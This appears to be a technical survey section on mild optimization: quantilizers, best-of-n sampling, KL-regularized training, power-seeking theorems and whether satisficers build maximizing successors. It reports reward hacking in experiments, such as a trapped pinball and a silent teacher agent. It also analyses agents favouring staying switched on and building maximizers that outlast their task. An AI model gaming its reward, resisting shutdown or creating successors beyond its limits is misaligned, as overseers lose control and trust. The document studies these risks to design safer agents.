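The bound assumes that harm is never negative. Carey defines an option's true value as the proxy U plus a hidden value I that the proxy leaves out. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, whose average hidden value Carey assumes is at least −k. The teacher can therefore leave things out of the proxy, but the demonstrations then have to show them. The designer's guarantee depends on how large or small I can be.

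If I can be very low but never above zero, Taylor's results apply, and the quantilizer has the best guarantee. Carey extends this to hidden values of up to some positive limit c. The guarantee then becomes

E[U] − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

The extra term covers hidden benefits that the quantilizer might lose by departing from the demonstrations. With q = 0.1, k = 1 and c = 1, the possible loss grows from 10 to 19.

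If the value of I can be very high but never below −c, the quantilizer loses its advantage. A maximizer loses at most c, so it guarantees the highest U minus c. Imitation guarantees the average U of the demonstrations minus k. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the larger of these two figures, so either maximizing or imitation always guarantees at least as much as anything in between.

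If the hidden value I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose people choose equally often between two plans, one with a hidden value of −1,000 and the other with +1,000. The average is 0, so the demonstrations look harmless. If U ranks the first plan higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses it every time and loses 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make the loss arbitrarily large. MIRI lists the same weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A designer should therefore ask whether the people who supply the base distribution often do things with large effects that cancel out on average.

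Carey also shows why a penalty for unusual behaviour cannot replace a random draw. Many algorithms take the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy and a score for resembling the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, as a car's steering angle does, each exact action has a base probability of zero. The chosen action is then infinitely more likely than under the base distribution, so no bound on its hidden loss follows. This result assumes that the harm could be confined to one exact action. If neighbouring steering angles do similar damage, the danger is smaller, but the designer has to assume that similarity.

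### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, giving them a proxy that differed from the true score. For each task, Carey also trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True score | Demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
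| Hopper, a simulated walker | Average forward lean at the ankle | Distance and time before falling | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played the Mountain Car games. For Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 attempts over about four hours, according to the paper, although its figures for the two players add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play.

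Carey built a quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by the proxy, keeping the top fraction q, and training a neural network to imitate those. The comparison agent imitated all of the demonstrations. The paper's text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its plotted results go down to 0.01. Each setting had five training runs.

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the plain imitator, but those with larger q were not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximizers but only partly true for the imitator.

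The results also don't match the theory, because quantilization worked best in Hopper and the guarantee holds only in Pinball. Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden value has an upper limit, since the penalty can only lower the score. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems don't cover. The agents had only samples from the base distribution, and the trained networks only approximated the behaviour of the demonstrations they kept.

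The amount of data may explain part of the result. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 attempts in Hopper but only about nine in Mountain Car and four in pinball, which is very little to learn from. Forward lean also correlates with good performance when people play Hopper, so selecting for it picks out better players. The study shows on three small tasks that imitating good demonstrations avoids some failures of maximization, but it provides little evidence about whether the 1/q bound would hold for a capable agent with a well-measured base distribution.

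### Random selection in language models

A language model is a convenient source of options for a quantilizer because it already assigns a probability to every answer. A designer can draw 100 answers from the model, rank them by a score, and return one of the top ten at random. A given answer has 100 chances to be drawn, and each drawn answer has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as under the original model. The bound for q = 0.1 holds exactly, even with a finite sample.

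The best-of-n method draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It has a similar limit, because it can return an answer only if that answer appears in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's original probability. Best-of-10 thus has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer, although it ends in an argmax. It maximizes over only the ten answers it drew, unlike a planner that searches its whole space of plans.

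*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a variant called Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of answers is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ (a standard distribution for counts). With μ = 9, the average is ten answers, and the limit is again tenfold. The paper's formulas can be used to compare the three methods by the rank of the chosen answer, where 0 is the worst answer the model could give and 1 is the best.

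| Method | Average rank | Chance of missing the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 0% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 0.90 | 37% |

The quantilizer does better, as the optimality theorem guarantees. Best-of-10 takes less compute, though, because approximating the quantilizer well requires sampling many more than ten answers.

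Soft best-of-n replaces the argmax with another draw. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as follows. The method draws n answers, calculates a score r for each, and returns answer i with a probability proportional to

exp(r_i / λ).

The number λ is a temperature. When λ is near zero, the draw almost always picks the answer with the highest score, so the method becomes best-of-n. When λ is very large, the scores hardly matter and the method returns an ordinary answer from the model.

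As n grows with λ fixed, the results approach what the paper calls the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the total to 1. This distribution has the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probabilities, weighted by the new ones. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most

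(1/n) × sinh²(1/(2λ)).

With 100 answers, this is 0.014 at a temperature of 0.5 but 55 at a temperature of 0.1, so the theorem is not useful for sharp selection with few samples.

The paper also gives an example with three answers, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Calculated from these figures, the average score is 0.28 for best-of-5 and 0.37 for the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence. Much of best-of-5's divergence comes from raising the probability of the second answer, which has only a middling score.

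A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer's limit does, because KL divergence averages over all options and a large proportional change in the probability of a rare one adds little to it. Suppose an agent follows the managers' base distribution except that it raises the probability of plan C from 0.0001 to 0.01 and shrinks the others in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.036, but plan C's contribution to the expected harm rises from 0.1 to 10, a hundredfold increase. The 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 1.2, over thirty times as much, but makes plan C only ten times as likely.

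The scale of the score also matters. If the workshop agent used output as its score and a temperature of 100, the tilted distribution would multiply plan C's probability by exp(10,000) and choose it almost every time. Soft best-of-10 would choose it about once in a thousand tries, because plan C seldom appears among ten draws. In soft best-of-n, the safeguard comes from the small number of draws, and the temperature may add nothing. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so rescaling the output doesn't affect it.

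### Tuning the draw

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* looks for the point where stronger selection starts to lower the true reward. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, adjusts n for best-of-n, μ for Best-of-Poisson, or the temperature for soft best-of-n. The paper reports that HedgeTune achieves better trade-offs between reward and distance from the original model than standard best-of-n. In each of the paper's four patterns, the true reward has at most one turning point, so a simple search can find it. The paper's claim that no other patterns are possible for any bounded true reward is too general. If quality rises and falls repeatedly along the proxy's ranking, the true reward can have several peaks as selection gets stronger, so a designer should check a wide range of settings.

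HedgeTune also needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. True scores are available in mathematics, where someone can check the answers, but not for damage that nobody has thought to measure. A quantilizer doesn't need true scores, but its bound is often far too loose for the designer to use in choosing the best setting.

*From Curiosity to Caution* changes the score rather than the sampling, and contrasts this approach with earlier work that kept the selected answers close to typical ones. The researchers tested its penalty for uncertain rewards on school mathematics problems, and also on harder mathematics and general reasoning without retraining the part that estimates uncertainty. The method still returns the answer with the highest corrected score, so its safety depends on whether the penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. A designer could combine the two repairs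 by ranking options with a cautious score, then drawing from the top fraction.

The robot-control experiments, which compared argmax with a weighted draw, and the mathematics experiments both scored outcomes that the researchers could measure. To test the quantilizer's main guarantee, an experimenter would need to hide one kind of harm from the score, as Carey did with the trapped pinball, and measure how often the unmodified model causes it. They could then run best-of-10, soft best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer on the same model and compare each method's increase in that harm with the permitted tenfold rise.

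## Testing whether random choice is enough

The 1/q bound covers a single draw from a base distribution that the designer knows. In practice, an agent would draw many times, and someone would have to estimate the distribution from data. Either change, or a very small q, can make the bound too weak to protect anyone. A draw that gives every outcome an equal chance also tends to pick outcomes that require the agent to stay switched on.

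### Drawing again at every step

Suppose an agent chooses one action at a time, each at random from the top tenth of what a person might do at that point. Each action becomes at most ten times as likely as it would be for a person. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely. In general, if the agent chooses each action from the top fraction q, a sequence of T actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely.

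The agent can reach this limit. Suppose a disaster takes ten particular actions in a row. At each step, a person would choose the required action one time in ten, and that action scores highest, so it makes up the entire top tenth. People would complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts, while the agent would complete it every time. An agent that drew once from the top tenth of whole ten-step plans would complete it at most once in a billion attempts.

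The factors multiply only if the steps combine to do harm. If an agent handles ten jobs that don't affect one another, each job causes at most ten times its usual harm, so the total harm is also at most ten times the usual total.

When steps are connected, a designer can raise q so that the agent draws from a larger share of the actions at each step. To keep a ten-step sequence within a tenfold rise, q has to be 0.1 to the power of 1/10, or about 0.79, at each step. The agent then avoids only the worst 21% of actions at each step, or the worst 2% if the sequence has 100 steps. The table shows how this lowers the plan's score when each of ten actions adds an independent, standard normal score to it.

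| Rule | Average score of the plan | Largest rise in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten draws, q = 0.79 each | 3.6 | tenfold |
| One draw over whole plans, q = 0.1 | 5.5 | tenfold |
| Ten draws, q = 0.1 each | 17.5 | 10-billion-fold |

Choosing a whole plan in one random draw gives a better score for the same guarantee. But a fixed plan cannot react to surprises, so the agent should draw a policy instead, and to rank policies it must predict how each would turn out. Linear programming can find the best policy in a reasonable time if the agent knows every state of its environment and harm is a sum of penalties for the states it visits, but few real tasks meet these conditions. *Quantilization*, an online index of posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

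Random seeds partly solve this problem. A program that imitates people uses random numbers to choose among the actions they might take, and fixing those numbers in advance turns it into a definite policy. The designer can generate 100 such policies, simulate the whole task with each, and run one of the ten best, chosen at random. No policy becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the original program, even if the simulation is poor, because simulation errors affect only the ranking. However, the method requires 100 simulations of the whole task, and a poor simulation will make the agent less useful.

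Another reply is to change how steps are scored. In the ten-step disaster, early steps may rank highly only because the agent counts what the later ones will bring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited time and instead rewards plans that a trusted overseer approves of. *MONA* (2025) used this method to avoid multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent exploits its reward through a series of actions. An agent that draws from the top tenth of steps under such a score would take a step towards disaster less often, unless the overseer also liked the step. The worst-case guarantee would be no stronger, though, because the factor is still 10 billion.

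### When the base distribution is a learned model

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good. But the designer has to estimate how much harm the heap contains. The paper also warns that demanding more performance raises the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

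Suppose a model learns from 1,000 decisions by managers who would never dump waste in the river. The data are consistent with both "never" and "rarely", so the model might give dumping a probability of 1 in 1,000. If dumping ranks highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses the model dumps waste 1% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer does so every time. Both rates satisfy the quantilizer's bound relative to the model's estimate, but no such bound holds relative to the managers' actual rate, which is zero.

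*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a close relative of the quantilizer. Developers often train a language model to maximize reward minus β times its KL divergence from a base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this objective is the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approximates, with β as the temperature. In theory, then, the trained model makes a weighted random draw.

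Training on human data brings the base model close to people, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the base model, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent can still be far from the people. If people never take some action that the base model and the agent each take 1% of the time, the agent's divergence from the base model is zero and the people's divergence from it is only about 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

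Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, with more weight on shorter programs. If one program predicts people well, another can copy it until some event that has never happened before, then pursue reward as hard as it can. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, because they behave identically until the new event.

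When the new event occurs, the predictor therefore still gives reward-seeking a small probability, and the agent can switch to it. The switch adds KL divergence in proportion to Δ. After that, the predictor gives continued reward-seeking a high probability, so the agent can keep behaving in a way that the people never would while adding very little further divergence.

More training data hardly helps. It lengthens the description of the simplest event that has not yet happened, but that length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the limit is on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the base policy is the trusted people's own.

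The theorem describes an idealized predictor that nobody can run. It implies danger only if we assume that nearly maximal reward is bad, for instance because the agent gets it by taking control of its own reward signal.

The accompanying experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model since superseded. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the unmodified model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each agent had a fixed KL divergence limit of 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per conversation. The researchers ran three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

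With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and more replies fit in the transcript when the agent was silent. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence and little to maintain it. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

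With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can adopt any behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. They infer that the agent had moved further from people than from the base model, but they didn't measure how real teachers behave. The experiment also leaves out a step of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

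These budgets are very loose for a quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer never diverges from its base distribution by more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and it could make the silent teacher at most ten times as common. The experiment is therefore better evidence against loose KL budgets than against quantilizers with a moderate q. With the same total budget, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of silent replies, so developers should limit the total divergence in long tasks rather than the divergence per word.

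Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the chance of dumping waste is 0.002, 0.001 and 0 under three explanations, the cautious model uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help.

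If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious model never overstates how likely people are to do something. Any limit relative to the model then also holds relative to the people, which would repair the quantilizer's bound too. The requests for help also become rarer over time. But in 2024 nobody knew how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to use a handful of trained models where a catastrophe is possible, because the set might miss the explanation that matters.

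Later work treats limiting optimization as one safeguard among several. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still includes it, on the intuition that an agent needs more optimization pressure to find ways of gaming its reward than to find the intended behaviour. *MONA* objects that distance from a safe policy is unrelated to risk. This is a fair objection to KL divergence, but a quantilizer's cap on each option's probability does limit risk, as long as the base probabilities are right.

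### Counting the bits of selection

In 2021 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in only log₂(1/q) bits. That is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001. The contributor saw this as a reason to abandon quantilizers, because MIRI had already studied controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found the methods unsatisfactory.

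If q = 2^(−n) and the base distribution generates strategies from random bits, each n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2^(−n). The best of them is therefore common enough to fill the quantilizer's top fraction q by itself, and any strategy that takes its place there must be at least as good. So the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer.

The other half uses a fixed list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction, so one should appear within the first few times 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can specify its position in about n bits and do about as well as the quantilizer. Both halves hold up to a constant number of extra bits.

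Best-of-n gives a simple check. Best-of-10 has an average rank slightly below the 0.1-quantilizer's 0.95, but best-of-20, which applies one more bit of selection, reaches it.

Whether random choice is enough depends on how much selection the task needs. Almost all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer that draws from random commands needs an extremely small q to make coffee. If the task takes 1,000 bits of selection, that may be enough to specify a short program that searches for the plan with the highest utility and carries it out. A q small enough to make the quantilizer useful may therefore also make it behave much like a maximizer.

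When the base distribution is human behavior, it already contains most of the skill needed. If people with a joystick get the robot to make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 succeeds every time, using only two bits of selection. An optimizer that can choose only among four ordinary human attempts is not very alarming. The equivalence is therefore a good argument against a very small q, but a weak one against quantilizers in general.

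It also compares the two agents only by utility, not harm. An optimizer limited to three bits is dangerous if one of its eight messages means "build as many factories as possible", so safety depends on which plans have short descriptions. A designer could give common human choices short descriptions by using log₂(1/p) bits for an option with base probability p. In the workshop, plan A would need 1 bit, B 1.7, E 2.4, D 6.7 and C 13.3. An optimizer limited to 3.3 bits could then choose only A, B or E. It would choose B every time and cause a harm of 2, less than the 0.1-quantilizer's 3.0.

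This deterministic optimizer obeys the same 1/q bound. It considers only options with p(x) ≥ q, so the cap on each option's probability, p(x)/q, is at least 1, and the optimizer can choose any of them with certainty. The rule fails when ordinary behaviour varies in its details. If no exact plan has a base probability above 0.001, the optimizer has nothing to choose at 3.3 bits (q = 0.1), whereas a quantilizer still has a top tenth to sample from. Randomness lets the agent draw on many individually rare options, but the protection in both rules comes from the base distribution.

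In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) makes the related objection that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. That describes the worst case the bound allows. In the workshop, the 0.1-quantilizer makes more than its managers do and causes less harm, because a safe plan happens to rank near the top. Jermyn's objection about computation is harder to answer, because finding the top millionth of a base distribution by sampling takes well over a million draws, each of which must be scored.

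### Why a uniform draw favours staying active

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner examined a satisficer that picks uniformly at random among its acceptable outcomes. He showed that for most ways of assigning utilities to outcomes, it still favours the larger set of outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other choice rules.

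The paper's example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of six possible orders. The paper works through these six cases for a maximizer. The table covers the same cases for Turner's satisficer and gives its chance of ending with a fruit.

| Ghost, cherry, apple | Threshold 8 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 0 |
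|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

At a threshold of 8, only the best outcome is acceptable, so the satisficer is a maximizer. Lowering the threshold spreads the choice more evenly but leaves the average chance of staying on at two thirds, because two of the three outcomes require staying on. If 1,000 outcomes required staying on and one required being switched off, the average would be 1,000/1,001.

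The general theorem applies to rules that the designer can retarget by changing utilities. For every assignment of utilities that makes the agent favour the smaller set, there must be n rearrangements that make it favour the larger one, and different starting assignments must lead to different rearrangements. Then at least n times as many assignments make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller. Turner's satisficer qualifies because its choices depend only on utilities, so swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry also swaps their chances of selection. A rule that always picks the ghost doesn't qualify, and a satisficer that breaks ties alphabetically may not either.

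Staying active and acquiring resources usually keep more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking. Their result does not mean that random behaviour is dangerous, because choosing an outcome at random is very different from choosing actions at random. Suppose a game has ten junctions, each with one safe move and three fatal ones. Death at each junction counts as one outcome, and surviving all ten leads to any of 1,000 endings. An agent that moves at random survives about once in a million games. An agent that picks one of the 1,010 outcomes at random and then steers towards it survives 99% of the time. The second agent needs skill to reach the outcome it picked, including the skill to stay alive.

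Turner and Tadepalli find the same divergence in another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions. If utilities attach to actions, most assignments favour one of the four actions other than climbing down. If utilities attached to final outcomes instead, and climbing down were the only way to survive, most would favour climbing down. A designer therefore has to know what the agent's options are before applying the theorem.

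The theorem covers quantilizers only if every outcome has the same base probability. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a formula for quantilizers with any base distribution, but rearranging utilities doesn't change the base probabilities. Suppose people let the ghost catch them 90% of the time and reach each of two fruits 5% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer ends with the ghost in 100%, 90% or 80% of games when the ghost ranks first, second or third, so the smaller set, which contains only the ghost, is more likely than the fruit under all six orders. With equal base probabilities, the fruit is more likely under four of the six.

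### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems show AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) mainly addresses a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies and discusses the 2022 paper more briefly, but several of its objections also apply to the satisficer.

He mainly objects that counting assignments ignores how designers choose them. For example, an agent that meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour one of the three bad options, but this gives no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to choose one. The theorem would support a prediction only if designers could easily end up with a rearranged utility function, which needs its own argument.

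Thorstad also distinguishes keeping options open from seizing control. An agent may prefer to stay switched on without wanting this enough to harm anyone. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced training methods will produce agents that seek power for most reward settings, and Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they prove.

In his most inventive objection, he replaces the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders can answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states equally, but then they are no longer counting states. If they instead accept the result, the danger has an easy fix.

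The first answer doesn't help with a satisficer that draws uniformly. Even if it values all the dream states alike, their number still affects what it is likely to choose. With one acceptable way to switch off and nine acceptable ways to stay on, it switches off 10% of the time. If the designer splits switching off into 991 variants, it does so 99.1% of the time. This works only if switching off meets the threshold, which normally means the agent has finished its task first. Anyone who lists more variants of staying on can also reverse the effect, just as extra wall colours made the harmful plan in the workshop more likely.

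Thorstad's criticism undermines the inference from what is true of most utility functions to what is probably true of a particular agent. It doesn't change the fact that neither choice rule, a threshold or a uniform draw, gives the agent a preference for stopping, so a designer who uses them has to put that preference into the utility function. Thorstad allows that the theorems show, at most, that designers need to apply some judgment.

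A suitable base distribution can partly make up for what the utility function leaves out. If the people it describes resist being told to stop in one case out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer that samples a whole policy once resists in at most one case out of 1,000, whatever utilities the designer assigned.

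## Checking whether the agent would build or become a maximizer

The choice rules so far constrain what the agent itself does. But one of its options may be to create a successor, either by building a separate agent or by rewriting its own code, and the successor would follow its own choice rule. If a satisficer creates a maximizing successor, the mildness its designer wanted is lost, even if the satisficer never breaks its own rule.

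### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to improve itself can very easily meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer.

1. A maximizer of U produces at least as much expected U as a satisficer of U in the same position.
2. Suppose the satisficer has a strategy S that meets its threshold. A maximizer in its place could also carry out S, or something better, so becoming a maximizer meets the threshold too.
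3. If S is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer and leaving S to it is easier than carrying out S directly.
4. Designers should therefore assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless they have programmed exceedingly good rules against the change.

The comparison in step 1 holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A commenter doubted this because a satisficer might sensibly refuse risky bets that a maximizer would take. Armstrong replied that this caution makes the satisficer worse at producing expected utility.

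He allows one exception, for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands instead of trying to take over the world, because a takeover attempt would provoke opposition. If customers refused to buy from a workshop run by a maximizer, becoming a maximizer could push the workshop agent below its threshold. The comparison also assumes that both agents are equally competent, so a successor with a serious programming error could do worse than the agent that wrote it.

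The successor must also maximize the right quantity. An agent may have several thresholds, and maximizing one quantity can ruin its chances of meeting the threshold for another. A reply in the thread proposes combining them into one number, the smallest margin by which any quantity exceeds its threshold. Even then, an agent that must make 100 units and keep injuries low can hand over only to a successor that respects both requirements, so a maximizer of output alone may not be acceptable.

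### Acceptable and preferred

Steps 1 and 2 show that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. One commenter asked why an agent that already expected enough utility wouldn't be content to remain a satisficer. The reply was that becoming a maximizer is an act that meets the threshold, and that an agent content to stay as it is would never get anything done.

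That reply compares the change with doing nothing. But the satisficer can also stay as it is and carry out S. This meets the threshold too, so under its rule the satisficer is indifferent between changing and carrying out S as it is.

In the 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong adds that a satisficer can act as a maximizer without breaking its rule, but a maximizer generally can't act as a satisficer.

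This asymmetry matters for an agent that gets many chances to change. Suppose it breaks ties at random and has a 1% chance of becoming a maximizer on each task. After 100 tasks, there is about a 63% chance that it has become a maximizer, and a maximizer has no reason to change back.

Step 3 supplies the missing preference, but only for an agent that breaks ties by effort. Other tie-breakers need their own analysis.

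### A game show that forces the change

In one case, becoming a maximizer is the only acceptable choice. The commenter BruceyB, whom Armstrong credits in the post, imagines a satisficer named Sally. Her utility is the number of paperclips she gets, and her threshold is an expected utility of 9. She appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

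As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9 paperclips because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, she therefore expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximizer would turn down the first prize and expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Rewriting herself as a maximizer meets the threshold and staying as she is doesn't, so Sally rewrites herself.

The result depends on how she breaks ties. After a win, 9 and 10 paperclips are both acceptable, and BruceyB assumes that she takes the first acceptable offer, as Simon's chess player takes the first mate he finds. If she held out for the second prize with probability p, she would expect 8.5 + p/2 paperclips, which reaches 9 only when p is 1. Breaking ties with a coin flip gives 8.75, so she would still have to change. If she broke ties by utility, she would already hold out for the second prize and would not need to change.

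Sally doesn't have to become a maximizer in general, either. A successor with a threshold of 10 would also refuse the first prize, as would one whose only new instruction is to refuse it. Her problem is that she applies the same threshold before and after the toss. To expect 9 at the start, she needs 10 after a win to make up for the 8 she gets after a loss. The workshop agent made a similar mistake when it kept its threshold at 100 after making 60 units by noon, but it produced too much as a result.

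The case is also unusually strict because Sally's threshold of 9 is the most she can expect, so only a maximizing strategy meets it. If her threshold were 8.8, a successor that held out 60% of the time would be enough.

### Choosing the whole strategy in advance

Another commenter replied that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose her whole strategy before the toss and kept to it. The thread connects this to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the strategy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Sally would compare "take the first prize", worth 8.5, with "hold out", worth 9, and choose the second.

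Armstrong concluded that such an agent already behaves as a maximizer in many situations. He added that it might still turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution if it couldn't be sure of working out every strategy in advance.

A further comment points out that a satisficer can still differ from a maximizer, because an agent that chooses among whole strategies can use its original tie-breaker when several pass. Suppose the second prize is 12 paperclips. Holding out with probability p is then worth 8.5 + 1.5p, so every p from one third to 1 passes. A maximizer always holds out. A satisficer that prefers to settle early holds out only a third of the time, and one that picks p at random could hold out with any probability in that range.

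Designers can therefore remove the pressure in Sally's case by applying the threshold once, to a policy for the whole task, so that the agent has no reason to escape its own later choices. But if "build a maximizing successor" meets the threshold, the tie-breaker still determines whether the agent chooses it.

### How the tie-breaker chooses a successor

Suppose the workshop agent can carry out plan B, which takes 40 hours of its own work and makes 120 units, or write a maximizing successor that makes 1,000,000 units. Both options meet the threshold of 100 units. The table shows what the agent does if writing the successor takes 10 hours and if it takes 60. For the last row, suppose that the people who supply the base distribution would write such a successor once in 100,000 tasks and otherwise carry out plan B.

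| How the agent picks | Successor takes 10 hours | Successor takes 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output | Builds it | Builds it |
| Least effort | Builds it | Carries out plan B |
| List order, plan B first | Carries out plan B | Carries out plan B |
| Uniform draw | Builds it 50% of the time | Builds it 50% of the time |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Builds it 0.01% of the time | Builds it 0.01% of the time |

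An agent that breaks ties by choosing the highest output already chooses as a maximizer would, so rewriting itself as a maximizer would not change its choices. It builds a separate successor whenever doing so would increase output.

Breaking ties by effort gives the result in Armstrong's argument only when building the successor takes little effort. Better programming tools could cut that work from 60 hours to 10 and change the agent's choice without any change to its code. The designer can counter this by counting all the work its successors do as the agent's own effort. The maximizing successor then adds a great deal of effort, because it has to run a plan that makes a million units. For an agent that minimizes its own effort, copying itself might also take less effort than writing anything new, and the copy would be another satisficer.

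The 0.1-quantilizer builds the successor at most ten times as often as the people would. Whether that is safe depends on how many tasks it handles. At 0.01% per task, it has a 63% chance of building at least one maximizer within 10,000 tasks, and even one may keep running long after the task that led to it. The rate would be much higher if the base distribution came from programmers who routinely write optimizing software.

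Forbidding self-modification isn't enough, because the agent can build a separate maximizer. A ban on maximizers would still allow other dangerous machines, and one commenter gives the example of a self-replicating paperclip maker that is nowhere near a maximizer but still extremely dangerous. Another commenter thinks the real problem with satisficers is that a simple way to reach a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers resources, and the helper may continue after the satisficer is satisfied. Someone replied that a rule against unleashing or becoming a maximizer "or something similar" would be very tricky to code.

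### Keeping expected utility inside an interval

A satisficer's threshold permits maximizing because it sets no upper limit. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong adds one. His doubly bounded satisficer has to keep its expected utility between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. In general, it can't turn itself into a maximizer of U, because the maximizer's expected utility might exceed b, or into a minimizer, whose expected utility might fall below a. Armstrong offers the design to illustrate how such agents behave and doesn't claim that it is directly useful.

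In the workshop, an interval from 100 to 150 units excludes plan C, along with any successor that would carry it out. Plans A, B and D remain. If the agent breaks ties by highest output, it takes plan B and causes a harm of 2. If it breaks them by lowest cost, it takes plan D and causes a harm of 300. The upper bound limits how high the agent can push U, but it doesn't limit any other score used to break ties.

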